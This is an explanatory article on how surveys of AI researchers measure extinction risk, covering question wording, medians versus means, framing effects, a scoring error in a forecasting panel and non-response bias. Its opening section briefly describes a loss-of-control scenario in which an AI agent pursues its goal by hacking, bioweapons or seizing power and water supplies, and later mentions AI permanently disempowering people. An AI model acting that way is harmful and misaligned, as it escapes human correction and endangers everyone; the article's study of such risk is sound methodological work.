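# Asking AI researchers about extinction risk: how polls are designed, what an unsure option changes, and how early positions harden or shift

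## What these exercises are and how they work

In surveys and forecasts of extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI), people estimate, usually as a percentage, how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of control over its own future. Most respondents are AI researchers, forecasters, or staff of AI companies and safety organisations. Some exercises also collect opinions on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. One long-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In public debate, people often call the estimated risk p(doom), short for "probability of doom". A Boston programmer seems to have coined the term in 2009, according to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*.

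Respondents judge roughly the same claim in every exercise, that advanced AI systems might act in ways people can no longer correct or stop, or that some group might use them destructively, causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's say in its future. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes the loss-of-control version, in which people hand more and more decisions to software agents, and an agent pursues the goal they gave it by dangerous means, such as hacking, bioweapons or taking over power and water supplies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction, in which no human remains alive, from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence and any means of regaining it. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without an acute disaster.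 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, means literal extinction, "the last human drawing the last breath", as he put it in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The ESPAI question combines extinction and disempowerment.

### A probability for something that can happen only once

A researcher who puts a number on such a claim is stating a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. If her credence in AI-caused extinction is 5%, she thinks it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty. Anyone can check the odds for the bag by repeatedly drawing and replacing a ball and counting the results, but extinction can happen only once, so her 5% describes what she believes on the evidence she has. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes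 that its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

Forecasters often have better evidence for the probabilities of other dangers. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three kinds of estimate. An inductive estimate comes from past cases, as when an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the thing works. Scientists can combine the two for asteroid strikes, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can relate an impact's energy to its frequency, and can extrapolate to impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. A subjective estimate is a guess based on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every probability of extinction from AI is such a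 guess, since there are no comparable past cases and no theory from which to derive a figure.

Waiting to see what happens would not show which forecasts were accurate either. Nobody would be left to score them after an extinction, and reaching 2100 without one would refute neither a 1% forecast nor a 30% one. A good record on other questions also helps less than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who work on separate sets of events. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Both are scored with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). By their calculation, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of scoring better. A forecaster could therefore overstate very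 small risks for a whole career without anyone noticing.

Several organisers of these surveys make only modest claims about what the answers show. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an early survey of experts, wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not make well-founded predictions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 ESPAI, point out that their respondents know AI research but have no special skill at forecasting, and they treat the results as one piece of evidence among several.

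In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, gives two reasons for asking researchers about extinction risk. The first is that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true, and a survey can show that it is false. The second is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is already relying on some view of the harms and benefits, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever decides. The first reason seems stronger, because it concerns what researchers think, which a survey measures directly, and it holds even if their numbers are poor forecasts.

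Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second reason. They accept forecasting as research and as an aid to private decisions, but argue that a government that restricts what people may do must be able to explain why, and that it can't do so with a number that has no method behind it. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in the forum post *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities can be useful even for this kind of policy. One reason in the post's summary is that if people state numbers about AI progress, others can track who tends to be right. This works for nearer milestones, which can be checked, but only indirectly for extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, compares forecasts of when AI will match human abilities with the scenarios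 of defence planners, who prepare for grave and plausible contingencies without first agreeing on the odds.

### Four kinds of exercise

The figures that reach the public come from four quite different sources.

| Kind of exercise | Respondents | Method | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass survey of published researchers | Thousands of authors from leading AI conferences and journals | Individual invitation; each person answers once, alone | Describing the spread of opinion in a field and comparing years |
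| Poll inside an organisation or community | Staff of one company, guests at one meeting, members of one network | Short questionnaire to a group that already exists | Finding out where the group stands and what it should work on |
| Forecasting panel or tournament | Recruited experts, practised forecasters, sometimes the public | Many questions over weeks or years, with written reasons | Comparing groups, checking accuracy, tracing disagreements |
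| Individual public statement | One person who chooses to speak | Interview, post or essay in the speaker's own words | Warning, reassurance or argument in public debate |

Mass surveys are meant to measure the opinion of a whole field. For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts took a year's papers from six conferences and journals and wrote to every author whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. It described the topic to them only as the future of AI progress. Grace and colleagues report that 2,778 replied. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions, so the team could cover many topics with a short questionnaire.

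Polls inside an organisation or community are cheaper and can reach people who rarely publish, but the respondents tend to share colleagues, reading and often a reason for being in the group. The same is partly true of an audience at an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of one such audience at Harvard University, with a question adapted from the ESPAI.

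Panels and tournaments recruit fewer people and ask more of each. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members repeatedly and reports their reasons along with their numbers. For example, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how forecasters reasoned about when governments will restrict AI models. Some took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that the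 dangerous threshold had arrived, while others thought that such voluntary restraint would replace government action.

In an individual statement, the speaker chooses the event, the deadline and the conditions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher figures from Geoffrey Irving, who said roughly 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Others give no number,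 such as the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Lists of such numbers therefore mix answers to different questions. The one in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) runs from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and some of that gap may come from what each man counts as doom. News outlets also disagree about who gave the September figure of 10%, which the Los Angeles Times attributes to Hubinger and L'Express to his former colleague Jacob Coxon.

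### Median, mean and a common misreading

Survey reports usually summarize the answers with a median, a mean or both. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 80 divided by 5, or 16%. A few very high answers raise the mean but leave the median unchanged. If the most worried researcher changes 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 22% and the median stays at 5%.

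Real answers have the same lopsided shape. On its general extinction question, the 2023 ESPAI had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. For the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Respondents differ more than either statistic shows. Individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Quartiles show some of this spread. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania cites quartiles of 1% and 25% for the December 2024 survey, so about a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and about a quarter said 25% or more.

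People often misread the median. A median of 5% means that the middle respondent gives extinction a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect extinction. In the invented group, one researcher in five thinks extinction is more likely than not, but you couldn't work out that share from the median. AI Impacts corrected this error with its own data in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). In the 2022 survey, the median respondent put 5% on "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, but 9% of respondents put at least 50% on them, and nearly half put 10% or more.

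Journalists have also made the opposite mistake. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created* explained the 5% median of 2016 as if everyone above the median considered extinction "overwhelmingly likely", though an answer of 6% is also above the median. Professionals make mistakes with percentages too. A LEAP question asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert expected 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability that the scenario would come true, then restored the original wording after readers objected, according to a comment under the forum post *Introducing LEAP*. Readers can avoid both mistakes by checking what the percentage measures.

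### Four design questions

Anyone setting up such an exercise has to decide what to ask, who answers, which answers to allow, and what respondents see of each other.

Organisers choose the event, the deadline and any conditions to ask about; the ESPAI alone has three versions of its extinction question. Who answers can matter at least as much. The median answer in the Harvard audience fell between 40% and 60%, against 5% among the ESPAI's researchers, although the two polls also differed in wording and answer format and were more than two years apart. The answer format determines how people without an estimate can respond. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, some put the risk at 60–80%, some called it low, and others replied that far too little is known for an estimate.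 A form that accepts only percentages has no place for that last reply. Polls also differ in what respondents see. ESPAI participants answer alone, XPT participants argued with one another for months, and participants in a Delphi study, the method behind the survey of 272 experts, answer again after seeing a summary of the group's earlier answers.

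## How the wording of the question changes the number

AI Impacts has three versions of its extinction question for researchers and gives each respondent one at random. Every version begins "What probability do you put on" and includes the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause is "future AI advances". The control version narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

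Earlier in the questionnaire, nearly all respondents also answer a question that AI Impacts has used since 2016. They assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist at some point, and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2023 answers below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and from Grace and colleagues.

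| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Overall impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

### A narrower event with a higher median

The control version has the highest median, which looks like a mistake. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction; somebody might also use AI to build a weapon. To be consistent, anyone who gives the control version 10% would have to give the general version at least 10%.

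No respondent can have broken this rule, because nobody saw both versions. The two medians come from different groups, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a few different answers can make a median jump. Suppose 51 of 100 people answering one version say 5% or less and the rest say 10% or more, so the median is 5%. If 49 of another 100 people say 5% or less, the median is 10%, though the groups differ by only two people. Something like this probably happened in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. The 51.4% must be from the control version, since a median of 10% requires at least half the answers to be 10% or higher. The median doubled even though that share differed by at most about ten percentage points between versions.

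Round numbers don't explain the difference in means, though. Going by the published standard deviations, the gap of 3.2 points between the control and general versions is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%, although only about 150 people answered each version. So the wording probably affected some answers. Naming a cause may make the event easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the control version as asking how likely extinction is if people cannot control advanced AI. A researcher who puts the chance of losing control at 20%, and the chance of extinction if that happens at 30%, should answer 6% to the question as written but would answer 30% to the conditional one.

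Adding a 100-year deadline had less effect. The mean for that version is 1.8 points below the general one. It should be lower, but a gap this small could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the two means imply that respondents place about nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. In the December 2024 round, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.2% for all three versions together (1,489 answers), almost the same as the 18.3% for the general version alone, so the other two versions combined must also have averaged about 18%.

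In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace uses the three versions to argue that the whole group's median for extinction at any time should be at least 5%. Anyone who gives extinction within 100 years a 5% chance must give extinction at any time at least 5%, and the same holds for extinction through loss of control. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the reasoning should extend to the whole group. The conclusion seems right, especially since the general version's median was itself 5%. But the argument assumes that respondents would be consistent across wordings, and the control version's median of 10% casts doubt on that. By the same reasoning, the general version's median should have been at least 10%, but it was 5%.

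### What the respondent is asked to imagine

All three versions of the question combine literal extinction with permanent disempowerment. Discussions of the same risk often include a third outcome, in which humanity survives and keeps control but loses most of the good its future could have held, for example by settling into a bad form of society that nobody can change. Philosophers often use "existential catastrophe" for any of these three outcomes.

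A hypothetical researcher illustrates how much the answer depends on which of these a question includes. She has thought carefully about the long-run effects of AI, and the probabilities she assigns add up to 100%.

| Outcome caused by AI | Her credence |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies after people lose control of AI | 2% |
| Everyone dies after somebody uses AI as a weapon | 1% |
| People survive but AI systems permanently disempower them | 4% |
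| People keep control but lose most of the future's value | 8% |
| Anything better | 85% |

A hypothetical researcher tells a journalist that the chance of AI killing everyone is 3%. She answers 7% to the general version of the ESPAI question, which also counts disempowerment, and 6% to the control version, where consistency requires a number no higher than her general answer. When a philosopher asks about losing most of the future's value from any cause, she says 15%. A reader who saw only the 3% and the 15% might think she had become five times as worried.

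Grace lists this ambiguity among the survey's real weaknesses. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover futures that would in effect end humanity even if some people were still alive, so the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Grace suspects the share is low, since some respondents mentioned other risks in written comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction. She adds that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

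The "extremely bad" question could in principle help separate the outcomes. Grace and colleagues note that answers to it are close to those on extinction and disempowerment, and suggest that respondents mostly meant one of those two by "extremely bad". The medians fit this reading well, but the means do not, even though they come from largely the same people (about 95% of respondents answered both kinds of question). Respondents gave all extremely bad outcomes together a mean probability of 9%, but gave extinction or disempowerment nearly 17%, averaged across the three versions of that question and weighted by number of respondents. If extinction and disempowerment both count as extremely bad, the second figure should not be higher than the first. The "extremely bad" question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, since it should,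 if anything, raise the first figure.

The average answer nearly doubled within one sitting, between the question with five outcomes and the separate extinction question. Some respondents might regard disempowerment as merely bad, for instance if they expect the machines to govern well. The format may matter more. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to take every point for catastrophe from another outcome, while someone filling in a single box can write 30% without considering the other 70%. Respondents also reached the extinction question only at the end of the survey, and thinking about AI for perhaps a quarter of an hour beforehand might have raised their answers.

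### Every task, or every occupation

Researchers' forecasts of when machines will match people vary even more with the wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another 774 about the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

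The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of every occupation being automatable by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. At the 10% level the two dates were much closer, 2027 and 2037. The gap at the 50% level also appeared in other surveys. It was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, going by the dates that Grace and colleagues report, and 56 in the December 2024 answers that Portfolio describes.

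Grace and her co-authors say they do not know the cause, but they mention several differences between the questions that might contribute. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who expect a war or a collapse could give later dates for occupations. Before the occupation question, respondents also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs first may have led them to give later dates for all occupations. The most common write-in answers for the last job to go were in computing and mathematics, so respondents weren't thinking only of manual work. From testing the questions, the team also suspects that some people include physical work when they think of occupations but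 not when they think of tasks, or consider when employers will really replace workers, despite the instruction.

A framing effect requires both questions to ask about the same thing, so if respondents understand them as being about different events, the gap is not purely a framing effect. Connacher Murphy, who works on the LEAP surveys, has said that people can reasonably dispute equating tasks with occupations. Even so, nobody has offered a convincing reason to expect occupations to take seven decades longer.

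The gap can also look less strange than it is when others retell it with looser definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite it as evidence of framing effects, but they describe high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a far lower bar than the ESPAI's, and it would not be surprising if machines reached it decades before they could do every job better and more cheaply.

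One option is to combine the questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this and recommends reporting a range: a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A single year, like 2047, is easier to quote, but readers can't tell from it that the answer depends on one word in the question.

### Fixed probabilities or fixed years

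AI Impacts also asks its timing questions in two forms. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, give the number of years within which they think the milestone has that chance of being reached. The other half see three dates and give the probability that the milestone will be reached by each. For machines doing every task, the dates are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises over time, and then average the curves.

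Grace and colleagues got different forecasts from the two formats, although in principle both describe the same curve. People who gave years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, in about 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern.

The same person could give different answers to the two questions. She might put the chance at 15% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40, because anything above 50% feels too confident for something nobody has seen. If she were instead asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, she might treat "about even" as her best guess and answer 20 years, rather than the 40 her first answers imply. Both answers could be sincere, and she may have had no curve in mind before somebody asked for one.

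The authors do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 17-year difference due to format alone is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Anyone comparing two polls should check that respondents were asked for the same thing in both.

### One in twenty, or one in fifteen million

Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect in a survey of college graduates, reported in 2023 with the results of the XPT. When the graduates gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. In another version, the researchers first showed them odds for rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's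 "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) gives these medians for human extinction, without naming a cause. Grace and colleagues describe a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude for existential risk from AI specifically.

The second median is 750,000 times smaller than the first. The second question both added examples and changed the answer format, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. The examples may have worked as an anchor, because a person who thinks extinction is less likely than death by lightning could choose a number below the one given for lightning. The format may have mattered as well. Somebody who only means "very unlikely" might stop at 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, since 5 is already near the bottom. The same person could just as well answer 1 in a million when the format is "1 in X", which has no smallest value. To separate the two explanations,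 a researcher would need two more groups, one that sees the examples and answers in percentages and one that answers "1 in X" without the examples.

If AI researchers are as sensitive as these graduates, a median of 5% is weak evidence of what they believe. Grace thinks this is unlikely and gives several reasons in the FAQ.

Her first argument is about rounding. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. That is persuasive about people who have a tiny number in mind, but less so about people who only have a feeling that extinction is improbable and must turn it into a figure on the spot. They are not rounding, and they may write 5% to mean "improbable".

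Grace also asks what 10% or 50% would mean if 5% really means less than 1%. Many respondents gave such answers, and she finds it strange to suppose that they were all trying to express minuscule chances. This is probably her best argument, since a researcher who writes 50% has clearly not confused a remote possibility with a small percentage. But it supports the upper half of the answers better than the median. The graduates' median was also 5% when they answered in percentages, and it fell to almost nothing with a different prompt.

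She also notes that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that the lower answers are not necessarily better. A large gap between two formats shows that at least one of them is unreliable, and 1 in 15 million looks very low for all causes of extinction combined. If an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, the chance of such an impact before 2100 is already around 1 in 1.3 million. Some people might survive it, but the total must also include the risk from nuclear war, engineered diseases and everything else.

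Her last argument is that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought more about the subject should have come across such examples and now give lower numbers. But in the ESPAI, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This seems the weakest of her replies. People who find the risk alarming are more likely to keep thinking about it, so the comparison does not show how further thought changes any one person's estimate. People can also read about AI without learning the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning.

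The published survey paper, more cautious than the FAQ, says that a similar effect might apply "at some scale" to the researchers, though their quantitative training might reduce it. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the forum post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, made a similar guess about the XPT. The employee said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that most of the XPT's experts already had views on these topics and superforecasters are more used to working with odds. Both guesses are reasonable, and AI Impacts could test its own by giving the "1 in X" version to a random part of its next sample, with and without the examples.

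### A share of the panel is not a probability

Organisers can also misread the answers to their own question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with the 23% for rapid progress in its first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Panelists read three descriptions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and were asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario.

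Bouchard compared this with an election forecast. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might well put the candidate's chance of winning at 80% or 90%. Similarly, two panelists who expect 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario will both write 30%, even if one is nearly certain of it and the other is barely convinced.

The pseudonymous writer titotal worked out, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, how far the probability a panelist gives an outcome can differ from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. In a simplified version of that calculation, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is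 also her best answer if the organisers penalise the squared error, as titotal says they did. If they penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. The same 23% belief can therefore lead to an answer of 36% or 20%, depending on a scoring rule that few panelists would think about.

The same calculation can be run in reverse. The published share of 23% is consistent with two different credences in rapid progress. If the average expert reasoned in this way, her credence would be only about 4%, but if she expected the whole panel to agree on the correct answer, it would be 23%.

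It probably isn't possible to recover the panelists' real credences, because nobody knows which question they thought they were answering. The full question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what it asked for. The report's footnote described yet another quantity, the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. One respondent, a superforecaster, later said on the forum that he had misread the question. If the people who wrote the report could mix up the versions, others on the panel very likely did too.

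Karger and Murphy, who both worked on the report, explained that the question was indirect because people in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid. That would make a plain forecast hard to score, while a count of the panel's votes is easy to check. Karger added that under this format, even a forecaster who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can accurately predict what his colleagues will say. titotal agreed that scoreable questions are useful but replied that one answer cannot reveal two beliefs. A panelist who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think the panel will vote at random.

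Bouchard published the criticism in November 2025, and by early December the institute had corrected the report and its announcement. Karger maintained that the error had little effect on the report as a whole, which contained 18 questions and supported each of its main findings with several kinds of evidence. titotal agreed that the criticism did not invalidate the rest of the report, but pointed out that the question at issue was one of the few about AI progress in general, and that the announcement had cited it twice.

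titotal's proposed repair is to ask two questions. The first asks for the probability of each scenario, which shows what the panelist believes. The second asks how the panel will vote, which the organisers can score later. Trying the question on a few people first could also have exposed the confusion. AI Impacts does this with the ESPAI by having test respondents talk through what they think each question means as they answer.

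The correction did not address Bouchard's other objection, which was to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow scenario, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots unloaded dishwashers in some homes. Panelists had no option for less progress than that. Murphy replied that "best matching" covered such a future, since anyone who expected less could still choose the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. But a scale that starts high may lead people to think of more progress as normal. Bouchard's broader point was that nobody can see such an effect in the answers to a single version. AI Impacts needed two versions to discover the gap between tasks and occupations. Murphy said that LEAP was running its own tests of wording and format. In a later wave, the panel gave timelines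 for a "rapid AI progress" scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

### When people may name only one worry

A survey can also ask an open-ended question, without naming the risk or offering a scale. In 2025 Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

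The headline of that article is stronger than the question can support. The 3% are the respondents who put existential risk first. The other 97% had to name something else or nothing, and the question doesn't show what they would have put second. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still name disinformation, because she is almost certain that it is already doing harm. The same views would place her in the 97% in this survey and in the more worried half of respondents in the ESPAI.

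The ESPAI contains evidence that many researchers hold both views. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. Respondents from the same pool gave extinction or disempowerment a median chance of 5% or 10%. These answers are consistent because a small chance of losing everything and a near certainty of lesser harm can both be worth worrying about. Respondents have to choose between them only when a question tells them to name one.

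The two surveys also differ in their samples, and Grace has criticised O'Donovan's for its 4% response rate. But even with identical respondents, there would be no reason to expect the 3% and the 5% to match, because the 3% is a share of respondents and the 5% is the median respondent's probability estimate.

Open questions are better for finding out what people think of without help. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes one that asked 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, in order of probability. The organisation counted people as aware of the risk if AI appeared anywhere among the three. Because the question didn't mention AI, the result shows how many people make the connection themselves, which a question about "future AI advances" could not show. The result also depends on which answers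 count as AI. The Observatory accepted "robots" and "computers", but not "technology".

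## Who is asked and who answers

A survey's population is the group its organisers want to describe. For the 2023 ESPAI it was everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six AI research venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The 5% median is strictly an estimate for that group. The population excludes engineers who build AI systems without publishing, as well as many people who study AI's effects on society. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the list leaves out FAccT and AIES, which she called the top venues for AI and ethics.

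Some members of the population never start the questionnaire, which survey researchers call unit non-response. Others start but skip a question or give up partway, which is item non-response. Both can cause non-response bias, an error that arises when those who answer hold different views from those who don't. The error in a reported share equals the proportion who didn't answer multiplied by the gap between the two groups. Suppose 80% of a population don't reply, and 50% of those who reply hold a certain view, compared with 40% of those who don't. The survey then overstates the view by 0.8 × 10, or 8 percentage points. A low response rate causes no bias if the gap is zero, but it can turn even a modest gap into a substantial error.

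### From 21,800 names to 2,778 respondents

AI Impacts started from a list of about 21,800 authors rather than picking experts by reputation. According to AI Impacts, it put the email addresses it could find in random order and formed two pilot groups of 1,003 people, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The team hoped the money would attract people whatever their opinions. One of the organisers had earlier doubted that payment made much difference, in forum comments under Grace (2023), a post about the 2022 round.

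Authors received an advance notice, then an invitation, then at least four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October 2023. The invitation did not mention risk, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part. Questions were also assigned at random, so respondents could not choose their topics. The invitation's wording did not fully hide the subject, since the emails, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, included some of their names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, which had attracted a lot of public attention.

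| Stage of the 2023 survey | People |
|---|---|
| Authors listed | about 21,800 |
| Email address found | 20,066 |
| Email address working | 18,459 |
| Opened the questionnaire | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Answered the "extremely bad" question | 2,704 |
| Answered one of the three extinction questions | 2,637 |

The survey received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Almost all the non-respondents never saw a question, so the problem is unit non-response. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for the question about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher.

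Only 655 people answered the 100-year version of the extinction question because the others received a different version. Some critics thought the low number meant that most respondents had avoided the extinction questions. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace also considers a pessimistic case in which the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end, and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. That answer is 5%, the same as the reported median, so skipped questions can't explain the result.

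AI Impacts' 15% response rate is below the median of 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys cited by Grace and colleagues, but above the rate of about 10% that the analysis suggests is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A normal response rate is not evidence that the people who replied are typical, however. The rate has also been falling, from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and about 10% in the December 2024 round.

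For that latest round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies. The team removed respondents it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of the total, which left 1,580 people in the analysis. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the same number. If a similar share of all the invitations went to the wrong people, the response rate among the intended recipients was about 10%. If few invitations were mistaken but those people replied unusually often, the rate could have been as low as 8%.

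### The worst case

Portfolio also reports that 51% of respondents in the 2024 round gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If 100 of 1,000 researchers replied and 51 gave such an answer, the views of the other 900 would be unknown. The true share could be anywhere from about 5% (51 of 1,000), if none of those 900 would say 10% or more, to about 95% (951 of 1,000), if all of them would.

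If a proportion r of the population replies and a proportion p of the replies express some view, the true share lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). The width of this range is 1 − r, the proportion who did not reply. Sending more invitations doesn't narrow it if the response rate stays the same. If half of 10,000 replies from 100,000 people express the view, the range is still 5% to 95%. The usual margin of error is much smaller, about 2.5 percentage points either way for the 1,489 people who answered. But it assumes that respondents are a random draw from the population, so it doesn't account for people choosing whether to take part.

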